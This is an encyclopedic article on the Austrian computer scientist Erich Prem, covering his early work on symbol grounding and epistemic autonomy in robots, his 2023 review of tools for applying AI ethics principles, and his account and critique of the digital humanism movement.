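# Erich Prem on AI ethics tools and digital humanism

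## Who is Erich Prem, and what did he work on before AI ethics?

Erich Prem is an Austrian computer scientist and philosopher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and on European research policy. He runs eutema, a technology consultancy in Vienna, and is active in digital humanism, a movement to shape digital technology according to human rights, dignity and democracy, which was named in Vienna in 2019. His main contribution to AI ethics is a 2023 review of proposed methods for putting ethical principles into practice. In the 1990s he worked on robots and on whether the symbols inside a machine can mean anything to the machine.

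### Career

Prem has a doctorate in computer science from TU Wien, where his field was AI, and another in epistemology from the University of Vienna, according to the latter's profile page, *Erich Prem*. He then did research at the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI), whose address appears on his papers from 1993 to 2004. In 1995 he was a guest researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Lab, according to TU Wien's *Erich Prem*. Rodney Brooks was building robots there that had no central plan or map, and Prem drew a good deal on that work in his papers of the following years.

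Prem founded eutema, a firm that advises on research and innovation strategy, in 2001. He often coordinates EU projects and evaluates research projects for the European Commission, so he comments on European technology policy partly as a participant. The EU also funds one of eutema's current projects, the European Digital Humanism Initiative. Prem has lectured at TU Wien since 2012, where he teaches digital humanism, and in 2021 he joined the philosophy department of the University of Vienna as a postdoctoral researcher.

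### Symbols that mean something to the machine

Prem's early research started from a question the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990): how can the meaning of a formal system's symbols belong to the system itself, and not only to the people who read them? A program can store the word "cat" and link it to "small", "furry" and "animal", but those are also symbols, and someone who has met a cat still has to supply the meaning. Symbol grounding is the attempt to connect at least some of the symbols to the machine's own sensory experience. It fits naturally with embodied AI, which studies intelligence by building robots that sense and act in the physical world.

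Robot builders had a practical version of the problem. Georg Dorffner and Prem wrote in *Connectionism, Symbol Grounding, and Autonomous Agents* (1993) that classical robotics had proceeded as if someone would soon invent an instrument that could turn a view of a room into clean descriptions such as "table" or "door", but nobody had. They proposed instead to give a robot simple sensors and a few drives, let a neural network form its own categories as the robot moves about, and attach words to those categories afterwards. A designer who programmed the categories by hand would build in human experience, which the robot does not share. Dorffner and Prem thought the burden of proof now lay with defenders of hand-programming, though they did not think they had shown it to be impossible.

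Dorffner and Prem's example is a household robot that fetches things. It has learned names for the rooms, but it keeps bumping into the kitchen table. When someone asks where it is, it answers with the symbol for "bathroom", perhaps because the two rooms produce similar sensor readings. The grounded symbol helps people explain the robot's behaviour. On the separate question of whether the robot *means* "bathroom", Dorffner and Prem followed Saul Kripke's reading of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. On that reading, no inner fact guarantees what a speaker means, so we have to grant that the robot means what we mean as long as it uses the word correctly.

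Two years later, in *Dynamic Symbol Grounding, State Construction and the Problem of Teleology*, Prem (1995) argued that a grounding system produces a model in the ordinary scientific sense, in which measurements turn things in the world into symbols and rules connecting the symbols predict what the world will do next. He illustrated this with a small neural network. He showed it up to five pictures of 5 by 5 pixels in a fixed order, each distorted by up to 25% and held for three time steps. One layer of the network sorted the pictures into categories without a teacher. Another attached names that a human supervisor had chosen and learned which name followed which. The network named the noisy pictures and recovered their order. It could also handle a cycle of six in which one picture appeared twice, because it kept a trace of what came before, although three of the four links around the repeated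 picture were weaker (0.7 to 0.85, against 0.95 for the others).

He then trained a network on a task, which was to signal whether the repeated picture was making its first or second appearance, and tried to attach names to the network's internal states. Names for the answers worked, but names for the pictures no longer did, at least when the system had only a small number of categories. The network had kept the distinctions its task required and blurred the rest. Prem concluded that "grounding is hardly possible" without knowing a system's goal.

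This is a toy experiment, and Prem claimed no practical use for the architecture. It does introduce purpose into the subject as a matter of engineering, before any philosophy of purpose. Prem also conceded that grounding symbols by connecting them to sensors does not answer John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. This was because Prem thought the kind of understanding at issue was linked to consciousness.

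### Epistemic autonomy

In *Epistemic Autonomy in Models of Living Systems*, Prem (1997) brought these ideas to artificial life, a field that studies living things by building models of them. Prem presented the paper at the field's European conference in Brighton.

It begins from a difference between robots and purely formal models. If a programmer writes that a simulated creature stands 40 cm from a wall, that is where it stands, and it makes no sense to ask whether the number is correct. A robot has to measure the distance with a device that dust or a weak battery can disturb, so the reading can be wrong and somebody has to judge whether it is good enough. Prem used the term epistemic autonomy for a system's own ability to make that judgement. He regarded it as a hard and unsolved problem for artificial systems.

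A simple example, not one of Prem's own, shows how much of this the designer normally does. A wheeled robot needs 20 cm to turn, and it is programmed to start turning when its distance sensor reads less than 30 cm. The sensor has drifted and reads 15 cm too high, so the robot starts turning only 15 cm from the wall and scrapes it. The designer checks the distance with a tape measure and subtracts 15 from every reading. To make this correction, the designer has to decide that the number is supposed to stand for a distance in centimetres, that the tape is right and the sensor wrong, and that an error of 15 cm matters while an error of 1 cm would not.

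One could automate the repair by fitting a bumper and programming the robot to lower the sensor's readings whenever the bumper closes while the sensor still shows free space. This robot recalibrates itself, but it is not epistemically autonomous, because the designer decided in advance to trust the bumper over the sensor. If the bumper jams, the robot will keep "correcting" a sensor that works. An epistemically autonomous robot would have to work out for itself that something is wrong, which instrument is at fault, and whether the fault is worth fixing. It has no access to the wall except through those instruments, so it would have to judge them by the outcomes of its own actions. But an outcome is a failure only relative to a goal, and if the robot's job were to scrub walls, the same sensor error might not matter.

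Animals face the same difficulty without a designer to help them, so it is useful to look at how biologists have described them. Prem drew on Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944), a Baltic-German biologist whose work helped lead to ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Uexküll adopted Kant's idea that a mind shapes the world it experiences, and asked what kind of world an animal's senses and limbs give it. His best-known example is the tick, which perceives a mammal only as a set of cues for action. It lets go of its branch when it smells butyric acid and bites whatever is at about 37 degrees.

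Prem (2004) later made this precise in *A Biosemiotic Framework for Artificial Autonomous Sign Users*, using a scheme from the psychologist Norbert Bischof. The tick can drop or stay, and an animal is either close by or not, which gives four outcomes: the tick feeds, rests, misses a meal or wastes energy. Let α be the state of the environment and φ an outcome's contribution to the tick's survival. If a signal *s* triggers the action *r*(*s*), then the meaning of *s* is the α for which φ(α, *r*(*s*)) is greatest. A strong smell makes the tick drop, and dropping contributes most to survival when an animal is close by, so the smell means "animal close by". The paper also defines error, which occurs when the smell is there but the animal is not.

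The same description fits the robots Brooks was building. They consisted of layered modules, each with sensors tuned to one behaviour and each able to drive the robot. Prem thought a designer who asked Uexküll's questions would choose better sensors for the job.

All of this depends on φ, so Prem readmitted purpose, or "finality", into the description of robots after modern science had largely thrown it out. Yazıcı (2018), in *The Relevance of Umwelt Theory in Embodied Artificial Intelligence Research*, reports that in the 1997 paper a system acquires objectives by anticipating results. In 2004 Prem gave a more deflationary account, in which "purpose" is shorthand for whatever selects among a series of similar systems. For ticks, that is survival. For a robot vacuum cleaner that has to find its charging station, it is the customers, who buy the models that can do so. This account makes purpose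 respectable, but it means that the customers, not the robot, decide what counts as success.

### Is a body enough?

Ziemke and Sharkey observed in *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* (2001) that Prem's *Semiosis in embodied autonomous systems* (1998) treated animals and robots as one category, without distinguishing the living from the non-living. Uexküll had distinguished them sharply. He held that a machine follows rules that humans have put into it and only humans can change, whereas an organism contains its own rule and can use it to repair itself.

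Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned this into a general objection to embodied AI in *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2008). Searle had already argued that putting a program into a robot would not give it understanding, because a camera only delivers more symbols to the man in the room. Froese and Ziemke, who wrote in the tradition of enactivism, which ties mind to the self-maintenance of living things, agreed that sensors and motors do not produce meaning. They also required that a system continually produce and maintain itself as a distinct individual, and that it regulate its dealings with the environment to stay viable. A tick that keeps misreading the smell will starve, while the robot with the bad sensor loses some paint but is otherwise unchanged.

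The enactivist objection does little damage to Prem's practical claim that one cannot say what a robot's signals stand for without saying what the robot is for. It does more damage to the idea of epistemic autonomy, because if the standard of success comes from outside, a robot can at most decide whether its readings serve somebody else's purpose. The enactivists' own first condition has been hard to meet in a machine, and some researchers have settled for robots in which the patterns of movement sustain themselves but the bodies do not.

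Philosophers now ask the same question about language models, which represent words as long lists of numbers, or vectors. The "vector grounding problem" is whether those vectors can be about anything in the world. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Florin Cojocariu (2026) argues that the problem remains unsolved, and that nothing within language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful command of words. Cojocariu is a master's student in Bucharest and others dispute his position, but his argument bears directly on the 1993 paper. Dorffner and Prem wanted grounding through the senses, and they also accepted correct use as the test of meaning. The two views seemed compatible at the time, because no machine used words well, with or without a body. A model trained only on text can now pass the test of use without any senses, so anyone who holds both views has to say which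 one they would give up.

### Frameworks and principles

Prem's later work concerns what people should demand of AI systems. It relies partly on an idea from outside robotics, the AI ethics framework, which is a document that lists ethical principles for AI systems, possible threats to those principles, and recommended remedies. Governments, companies and professional bodies have written many of these frameworks, most since about 2016.

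The habit of working from a short list of principles comes from medicine. In the Tuskegee study, US government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. After the press exposed the study, Congress set up a commission on research with human subjects, whose Belmont Report of 1979 named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In the same year, the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which has four: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence (do no harm), beneficence (do good) and justice. Principlism is applied ethics done by weighing such principles against each other, with no fixed priority among them. When a patient refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life, autonomy conflicts with beneficence, and the doctor has to judge which matters more.

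In 2018 Luciano Floridi and colleagues compared several sets of principles for AI and found that the four principles of medical ethics covered most of them. They added a fifth, explicability, which requires that people can understand how an AI system works and that someone answers for how it works. This fifth principle is mainly a condition for applying the other four. For example, if a bank's software turns someone down for a loan, that person cannot tell whether the decision was just until somebody can explain how the software reached it.

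## How do AI ethics principles become tools, and what did his review find?

An engineer told to make a bank's loan software just and explicable still does not know what to build. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) wanted AI ethics to enter a second phase, in which researchers would work out how developers could apply existing principles. They collected more than a hundred tools and methods that might help. In *From ethical AI frameworks to tools*, Prem (2023) reviewed the same collection and sorted the proposals by type. He found many algorithms for a few issues that can be expressed mathematically, and mostly general advice for the rest.

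### Why principles are hard to build from

According to Prem, people can agree on principles because the principles aren't tied to a particular situation, but an engineer always works on a particular system. Medicine has the same difficulty. A doctor can't decide what to do with an unconscious patient from respect for autonomy alone, but hospitals have procedures for that situation, ethics boards, and a long record of published cases. AI ethics adopted the principles without the practices that help doctors apply them. Some of its concerns, such as bias in computer systems, are also too new to have been studied as closely as medical ethicists have studied beneficence.

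The lack of a fixed priority among principles is a problem for engineers too. In *Approaches to Ethical AI*, a 2024 textbook chapter, Prem gave the example of a system that looks for cancer in medical images and might be more precise if it also had the patient's full history of sexually transmitted diseases. Asking for that history would bring beneficence into conflict with privacy.

Breaking the principles down into requirements helps only partly. Morley and colleagues divided explicability into traceability, explainability and interpretability. A developer can act on traceability by documenting the data and processes behind a decision, but it is much less clear when a system counts as interpretable.

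Prem also asked whether a system made of ethical parts would be ethical as a whole, and left the question open. Such a system might not be. To take an example that is not Prem's, a firm could use a fair program to rank job applicants and still hire only men if another program showed the job advertisement only to men.

A defender of principlism could answer that nobody expected principles to decide cases on their own, in medicine or elsewhere. Prem would probably agree, but his complaint was that AI ethics frameworks often do no more than list principles.

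### Sorting the proposals

Morley and colleagues searched academic databases and the web in 2019, looked at over 1,000 results and reviewed 425 sources. They placed the tools they found in a grid of the five principles against seven stages of development. They concluded that tool-makers relied too heavily on explicability, paid little attention to effects on society as a whole, and produced tools that were hard to use.

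Prem started from the 106 references in which they had found these tools. About 60% were academic papers, and the rest included standards, consultants' documents, software collections and blogs. He excluded four from his analysis of approaches because two had disappeared from the web and two made no clear proposal for building a system. With no ready-made scheme for classifying the others, he gave each a provisional category, merged or dropped the categories with few members, and then classified the material again. A reference could fall into more than one category, for example if it offered both an algorithm and software.

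The final categories include algorithms, checklists, audits, licences and declarations. A declaration gives people information about a system or its data. For example, a "model card" describes what a trained model can do and where it has weaknesses.

Prem then asked where in the making of a system each kind of approach would be useful. He combined three existing descriptions of AI development, one of them his own, into nine steps:

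| Step | What needs attention | Prem's example of an approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Business and use-case development | Overall benefit and harm | A framework for involving the public |
| 2. System design | Participation of those affected, human oversight | A standard for ethical design |
| 3. Data creation | How developers collect or acquire data | Datasheets that document data sets |
| 4. Data understanding | Data quality, possible bias | An audit method for detecting discrimination |
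| 5. Pre-processing | How the data enter the model, bias | None |
| 6. Model training | Bias, interpretability | An algorithm that balances fairness and accuracy |
| 7. Test and evaluation | Accuracy, resistance to attack | A toolkit for bias audits |
| 8. Deployment | Longer-term impact | A licence that limits how people may use the system |
| 9. Monitoring | Effects on society, democracy and the environment | None |

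He did not assign every approach to a step, since many are useful at several, so these are examples and not a count.

### What he found

Prem counted 137 approaches, of which 26% were algorithmic methods, 18% frameworks and concepts, and 12% software. He also counted 115 mentions of ethical issues. About 23% concerned ethics in general, 19% privacy, 18% fairness, 16% explainability and 10% accountability. Transparency, accuracy, diversity, robustness and reproducibility made up the remaining 13%. The tables contain two small errors that don't change the order of the categories. The printed rows of the table of approaches add up to 135, and the row for fairness gives a total of 21 but lists 19 references.

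Prem found twelve algorithmic approaches to fairness, twelve to explainability and seven to privacy. For ethics in general, he found fourteen frameworks and five process models, which describe a procedure for developers to follow. So approaches with more precise instructions for developers usually dealt with narrower problems. The frameworks largely share the same principles, but Prem found that the tools differed widely, even within one issue. He saw little reason to expect one algorithm that everybody would accept, even for the clearest issues.

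Prem also found that few approaches dealt with democratic control of AI, existential threats, echo chambers, environmental impact or the hidden labour of clickworkers. He could hardly imagine a software library for problems like these. He pointed instead to the engineers of aircraft and nuclear power plants, who manage the risk of catastrophic failure through strict rules and certification.

He noted that the tools did not include ethics boards, published examples of good practice, ways of managing consent, or labels like those on household appliances. He also called coaching and consulting essential. As a consultant, he stands to benefit from that view, and he disclosed his work for eutema in the article.

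### Fairness as a property of a classifier

Prem suggested that many people write algorithms for fairness and few write them for democratic control because of where they locate the problem. If fairness is a property of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, the obvious remedy is to adjust how it learns. If fairness is about how an institution treats people, adjusting the program may not be enough, and what counts as fair becomes a political question. Developers cannot avoid that question, because any working classifier distributes outcomes across groups in some way and so implements some definition of fairness.

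Fairness has many definitions. A lender could aim for the same average credit rating for men and women, the same chance of refusal, or a decision that stays the same when only the applicant's sex changes.

An invented medical test illustrates how two definitions of fairness can conflict. Of 100 men, 40 are ill, and of 100 women, 20 are. A perfect test flags exactly those people. Its error rates are equal, at zero for both sexes, but its selection rates are 40% for men and 20% for women. If the developer makes the selection rates equal by having the test flag the 30 likeliest cases in each group, it misses 10 of the 40 ill men, who go without treatment, and gives 10 of the 80 healthy women a false alarm.

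Equal selection is a bad idea here, because the purpose of the test is to identify who is ill. It might be better in university admissions, if past decisions in the training data partly reflect prejudice against women. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so somebody who knows the application has to decide which definition fits.

### When only a warning is left

Prem gives an example of a problem that no definition of fairness can fix. Developers have built a medical classifier from a limited data set with too few women in it. They could collect more data, but that may take too long or cost too much. They could generate artificial data, but this will not show how a disease appears in women if nobody has recorded it. They could use a fairness metric to measure how much worse the classifier does for women, if the test data include enough women, but this would not improve the classifier.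 Giving up the system would deprive men of a diagnosis that works. Prem thought people might still want to use it, and that the usual course was then to warn them about the shortcoming.

A warning leaves the ethical decision to the doctor or the patient. Most of the tools in the collection did not help with this, because their makers had assumed that developers could remove the problem. Prem found little guidance on what to tell people, how often to tell them, or how to obtain meaningful consent from people who may not understand what they are agreeing to.

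Before relying on a warning, however, a hospital could use the classifier only for men, or have a doctor check every result for a woman. Prem's list includes licences, which could restrict its use to men. Women would still not benefit as men do, but they would be safer than if they depended on a busy doctor reading a notice.

### How well the review has held up

Prem inherited the sample's limits. Morley and colleagues stopped searching in July 2019, well before large language models came into wide use. They also left out most of the research on fairness in machine learning, saying that there was too much of it and that it was mainly about statistical definitions. Including it would probably have raised the share of algorithms further. Finally, they excluded tools made for a single industry. This matters more for Prem's argument, because he wanted approaches that fit a concrete application,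 and he could not learn from this sample how many existed.

The empty steps in Prem's table are also open to question. Morley and colleagues had listed a procedure for privacy audits under monitoring. They had also listed a program that removes unnecessary data from what another program receives, and called it a pre-processor. Both references are among Prem's 106.

Prem reported no second coder, although he acknowledged that some proposals were hard to classify. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide a partial check in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, which examined 226 tools and drew on the lists in five earlier reviews, including Prem's. Two of them independently labelled part of the material and agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 for stages of development and 0.82 for the people involved (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Like Prem,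 they found few tools for deployment. Unlike him, they found that data processing was among the better-supplied stages, so his gap at step 5 may be an artefact of his sample or his coding. They also found that most tools are for designers and developers, with few for managers, users or the people whom a system affects, a pattern Prem's categories could not reveal.

In a larger comparison, *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) analysed 938 tools in a catalogue kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Transparency, fairness and robustness had the most tools, while explainability had few. Prem, by contrast, counted 18 mentions of explainability and only 4 of transparency. These results may not conflict, because the two terms overlap and the OECD's classifiers may have put under transparency what Prem put under explainability.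 Environmental impact remained neglected.

The catalogue does contain 24 quality marks, which are similar to the labels Prem had found missing. Most apply to testing and monitoring, and few to design or data collection, so the gap among quality marks is almost the reverse of the one he described.

Language models are hard to fit into the nine steps for a different reason. Prem set the steps out as one development process, but a firm that builds a chatbot today often starts from a model that another company has trained. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who work in industry, describes this split between companies as a practical obstacle. A bias audit is hard for either company to carry out alone, because the makers of the model may have no access to data about its eventual users, and the firm that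 has those data may know little about how the model was developed.

### Do people use the tools, and do they work?

Prem said that he relied on each proposal's own description of what it addressed. He did not try to find out whether the proposals worked. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications about 27 tools for evidence that the tools worked. It distinguished usability, how easily people can apply a tool, from effectiveness, whether applying it causes the change its makers wanted. A form for documenting data sets is usable if developers can fill it in, and effective if, say, fewer people then misuse the data. Most of the evaluations were small laboratory studies of usability.

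Kuehnert and colleagues found that the makers of only 36.3% of the tools they studied mentioned any check of usability or effectiveness, even though a hypothetical case study counted as a check.

Recent evidence suggests that practitioners use AI ethics toolkits more than they used to. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners seldom used them until about 2022, and many developers had never heard of them, but studies since 2023 describe teams adopting the tools and adapting them to their own work. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) still reports, from earlier studies, that practitioners seldom use them. The review by Deng and colleagues is better evidence because it covers many more studies and tracks the change over time. However, it relies mostly on what practitioners told interviewers, and people who agree to talk about responsible AI may use such tools more than their colleagues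 do.

Developers now use these tools more, but not always well. Some developers in Deng and colleagues' review tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, although other data can often reveal a person's sex. Others ran every fairness metric in a toolkit and picked some to justify the model. The invented medical test shows how easy this is, because a perfect test passes if the metric is equal error rates but fails if it is equal selection rates.

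Outsiders could catch some of this, but according to *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025), an earlier assessment found that most ethics tools are for checks inside a company. The tools also offer little to an employee whose manager does not want to hear the result. The study behind the University of Auckland's *Seeing like a toolkit* found little guidance in them on power within organisations. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, more than 120 of which mention that companies put other AI work first.

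Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, question the idea that principles come first and practice then fails to live up to them. They interviewed 14 people who design or oversee AI systems against human trafficking, a field where almost everyone is committed to an ethical purpose. Much of the ethics there lies in choices that look technical. For example, developers treat some features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but those features also occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. Whoever selects the features helps decide whom the police will watch, and may not see this as an ethical decision. The interviews suggest that a better tool for each principle would not affect some of the most important decisions, though 14 interviews in one unusual field cannot show that commercial firms have no gap between what they profess and what they do.

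Prem had partly taken this view. He said that turning principles into requirements was research in its own right, not mere translation, and he proposed that AI ethicists follow doctors in defining standard situations, publishing what good practice looks like in each, and debating it. Nineteen of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review propose tools for a particular application, field or stage of development, often designed with the people who would use them. This is close to what Prem had in mind. But only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment, so it is too early to say whether tailoring a tool makes it more effective or only easier to use.

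## What is digital humanism, and how does Prem judge it?

In his 2023 review, Prem found few tools for problems that no developer can fix alone, such as democratic control of AI. He has worked on those problems mainly through digital humanism, a movement whose founding text is the Vienna Manifesto of May 2019. Prem did not write the manifesto, but he has since helped to run the movement, edited two books about it and published a fairly critical account of what it stands for.

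### The Vienna Manifesto

The name "digital humanism" is older than the movement. Milad Doueihi used it in French in a 2011 book, and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld published *Digitaler Humanismus* in 2018. In April 2019, TU Wien's Faculty of Informatics held a two-day workshop on the subject for over 100 people from universities, government, industry and civil society. According to TU Wien's *Summary*, the participants discussed a manifesto at the end of the workshop and finished it online over the following weeks.

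TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019) opens with a warning from Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, that "the system is failing". Its authors saw great opportunities in digital technology, but they also held it responsible for monopolies, surveillance and the spread of extremism. Five of their eleven principles concern technology and law:

- Designers should promote democracy and inclusion.
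- Online platforms should protect privacy and free speech.
- Governments should make effective rules for software, based on public debate.
- Regulators should act against technology monopolies.
- Humans should make the decisions that affect human rights, with machines only in support.

The other six are about how researchers, engineers and teachers should work. They include cooperation between disciplines and early education about computing and its effects on society. The manifesto gives universities a lot of space for a political document, but most of its authors were academics.

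Prem is an organiser of the movement, though apparently not one of its founders. He is not among the 32 authors named in the manifesto (he later counted 31), and TU Wien's *Program* for the workshop does not list him as a speaker, moderator or panellist. He may have signed the manifesto later, but TU Wien's *Supporters* names only the latest ten of 1,269 individual signatories. TU Wien lists him on a committee for a follow-up workshop in November 2020, and he now sits on the movement's steering committee, according to TU Wien's *Committee*.

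### People as a resource

Prem was one of four editors of *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (Werthner, Prem and colleagues, 2022), which contains 46 short contributions by 60 authors. His chapter, "Our Digital Mirror", treats digital technology as a mirror in which people can see what they are like. To explain what they see, Prem drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought that modern technology makes everything appear as a resource. For example, a river appears as a supply of energy once engineers plan a power station.

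Prem argued that digital technology uses people in two ways. A platform takes users' posts and clicks as raw material for a model that predicts their behaviour. It then earns income by selling advertisers the chance to target the same users.

Prem used online discussion as his example. A platform has reason to encourage whatever keeps people posting, even if they learn nothing from each other. He thought better technology could not fix this on its own, because somebody has to decide what public discussion is for. He pointed to forums with other purposes, such as MIT's Local Voices Network, which supports conversations within local communities, and LinkedIn, where people focus on business. LinkedIn is an odd choice because it also collects its users' data and sells advertising. If discussion is better there, that suggests a platform can improve conversation while still treating people as a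 resource.

Prem also co-edited a textbook, *Introduction to Digital Humanism* (Werthner, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a summer school at TU Wien in 2022. Its seven editors leaned towards rejecting technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course whatever people want.

### Five principles

The movement still had no agreed definition. Prem (2024), in *Principles of digital humanism*, tried to say what its members had in common, and acknowledged that he was writing as a participant. He proposed five principles:

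1. Digital technologies are changing us and our lives.
2. Digital technology must protect people and the environment.
3. Digital technology should strengthen democracy and society.
4. People can shape how they use and apply digital technology.
5. Machines are not people.

The environment is a new element, as none of the manifesto's eleven principles mentions it. Under the second principle, Prem also treated privacy as part of human dignity, which in his view means that people cannot sign it away by contract. If privacy were only a kind of property, a company could buy it from its users.

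Under the third, he took up Philipp Staab's proposal to regard companies such as Amazon and Apple as owners of markets rather than ordinary monopolists. These companies decide who may sell in their stores, what commission sellers pay and what information sellers get. A regulator who looks only for high consumer prices could miss this power.

The fourth principle is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the movement's writing. Edward Lee, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the manifesto, argued in the opening chapter of *Perspectives* that humans cannot lose control of technology because they never had it. In his view, engineers vary existing software much as mutations vary living things, and users and their culture help determine which variations survive. Lee thought privacy laws had achieved little because they target companies, while users give up their privacy even after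 a plain warning.

Prem answered that people who lack full control may still have some. Farmers and breeders do not control evolution, but they have changed many plants and animals. Lee would not disagree, since he also wanted to "nudge" the process. But Lee wanted laws to address the public's use of technology as well as its producers, whereas Prem put more emphasis on democratic institutions setting rules for companies.

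### Care instead of a human essence

Humanists have often asked what sets humans apart and answered with reason, language, creativity or consciousness. Prem suggested that digital humanism might do better with the Latin idea of *humanitas*, or kindness. The main questions would then be what a technology does to the people it affects and how to look after them. Answering them takes practical wisdom more than a definition of the human.

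This approach depends less on what machines cannot do, an advantage Prem did not spell out. Fluent chatbots created a problem for anyone who based human dignity on the ability to use language, but they do not affect a duty to take care of people.

Care also extends beyond the individual user. Prem observed that many companies already make the human the measure of their products, but by "human" they mean a single customer whose clicks bring in money. He thinks this leaves society out of the design, and that it is hard to put back later. For instance, a social network might test whether each reader likes their feed but never examine how all the feeds together affect an election.

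### Why treat the problems together?

Digital humanists discuss privacy, monopolies, work, democracy and much else, and Prem defended this breadth with an example. Cheap and efficient hardware made large online platforms possible. People's use of the platforms produced personal data on an unprecedented scale, and companies used the data to build models that predict behaviour. The companies became very powerful by using these models for marketing and control. Prem concluded that work on privacy or AI ethics alone is valuable but insufficient.

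The example does not quite establish this. If the problems form a chain, fixing one might be enough. A ban on targeted advertising, for instance, would remove much of the reason to collect the data. The example does show that fixing one problem can leave the others in place. A platform could train its models without any personal data leaving users' phones. This would improve users' privacy, but the platform could still predict what they will do and profit from steering them.

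Because the problems are so varied, Prem described digital humanism as engineering, politics and philosophy at once. The engineers try to build better systems, though he warned against offering an app where society needs to change. The philosophers ask, among other things, which decisions people should never leave to machines. Politically, he found the movement often liberal or social democratic, occasionally "mildly Marxist" and sometimes conservative, and concluded that it stood above party lines.

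That may be too generous. As in AI ethics, the agreement may last only as long as the principles stay general. Most parties can support "strengthening democracy" but are less likely to agree on whether to break up a particular company.

### Where Prem finds it lacking

Prem belonged to the digital humanism movement but did not regard it as a discipline, since it had no methodology, body of knowledge or institutes of its own. He found its response to the problems "not yet fully convincing", especially because it offered few technical alternatives. He also thought developers could not use it directly as a guide to building systems, much the same complaint he had made about AI ethics frameworks.

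He thought digital humanists might have more success in setting limits on technology and informing the public. *Between Principle and Practice* (Mesarčík and Slosiarová) offers some support for this. It uses his five principles to assess the EU's AI Act and finds that the law only partly fulfils them. The principles can evidently help someone criticise a law, even if they don't tell an engineer what to build.

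Companies had begun to take an interest in digital humanism, but Prem noticed that they were reinterpreting it. They liked inclusivity and interfaces that suit human users, and had more difficulty with limits on their own power. A firm could make its app easier for blind people to use and call this digital humanism. That would be a real improvement, but the firm could still collect as much data as before and gain power from it.

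Prem's most philosophical criticism is that the movement's name contains a paradox. Computation offers a general model of practically everything, including living beings, which in practice implies that people and machines are equivalent, whereas humanism gives people a special place. Prem did not think digital humanists had drawn a clear line between people and machines.

The paradox is not very strong logically. A computer can model a storm without anything getting wet, so its ability to model a person does not make the person a machine. But institutions often act as if the model were the person. A bank that refuses a loan because of a score and will not listen to the applicant treats the two as equivalent, whatever its managers believe about the mind.

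### Is it really a critical post-humanism?

Despite these doubts, Prem classified digital humanism as a critical post-humanism, a form of humanism revised to answer charges of individualism, colonialism and neglect of nature. He pointed out that digital humanists criticise computer science for focusing on the individual, discuss colonialism and the misrepresentation of women online, and have recently turned to the environment.

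The movement's membership only partly supports the label. All 32 manifesto authors gave affiliations in Europe or the United States. *Perspectives* includes a chapter on decolonising technology whose authors include researchers from the Global South. Two of the 38 current steering committee members work at African institutions, but nearly all the others are in Europe or the United States.

Three other accounts challenge the label more strongly. Prem's paper discusses none of them, but it contains at least a partial reply to each.

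In *What is digital humanism?*, Coeckelbergh (2024) wrote as a "critical friend" of the movement and asked it to become more critical, more posthumanist and more political, which is roughly how Prem already describes it. Coeckelbergh noted that its supporters tend to define humans by contrast with machines, a habit he called "negative anthropology" and traced back at least to Descartes. Prem can reply that he prefers care and relationships to a definition of the human, but his fifth principle, "machines are not people", is a clear example of negative anthropology. His reply on politics is better, because he explicitly treats digital humanism as a movement that aims to limit the power of large companies.

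In *Exit (digital) humanity*, Lucci and Osti (2024) argued that digital humanists rely on unstated assumptions about the "human being", partly shaped by particular cultures and periods. Prem had conceded that definitions of the human change over time and that humanists often had a white European academic man in mind. But he also wanted technology to accept people as they are, which is hard to reconcile with his first principle, that technology is changing them. Writing and spectacles have changed people too, so it is unclear which version of them technology should accept. Prem allowed for change by adding "what they can become as human beings", and he said that digital humanists would have to decide which old values to keep, but he did not offer a way to decide.

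Christian Fuchs (2022), in *What Is Digital Humanism?*, defended a "Radical Digital Humanism" and called on all humanisms to cooperate against new fascisms in the digital age. Coeckelbergh observed that Fuchs also questions the capitalist system. From this position, Prem's version of digital humanism would be too moderate. Prem agreed that markets do not guide technology towards a better future for everybody, but he proposed democratic regulation and more public investment rather than an end to capitalism. Fuchs's call for an alliance of humanisms also shows that a radical critic of digital power need not be a posthumanist.

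Prem's label therefore describes where he wants the movement to go more accurately than it describes the movement as a whole. The movement was concerned with society from the start and took up the environment later, and it still draws a quite traditional sharp line between people and machines.

### Transhumanism and super-AI

The same line explains why Prem rejects two ideas about the future. Transhumanists want to enhance human bodies and minds with technology, perhaps to the point of immortality. Prem objected that they see people as deficient, when the aim should be to improve technology. Other writers, including Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, expect a "super-AI" to surpass humans. Prem used the term "post-humanism" for the belief that such an AI will make human bodies, and eventually humans, useless, and distinguished this from critical post-humanism.

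According to Prem, digital humanists find this prospect improbable. They also find it "completely alien" because it disregards people and human society as ends in themselves. He adds that those who look forward to it do not explain what measure, other than a human one, would make it count as progress.

The claim about probability is a forecast. Prem gave no argument for it, and it looks weaker now than when he published it in January 2024. AI systems now outperform experts at many intellectual tasks and do a growing share of the research that leads to their successors. Digital humanists can therefore no longer dismiss the question of a super-AI as far-fetched, though none of this proves that one is coming or that anything about it is inevitable.

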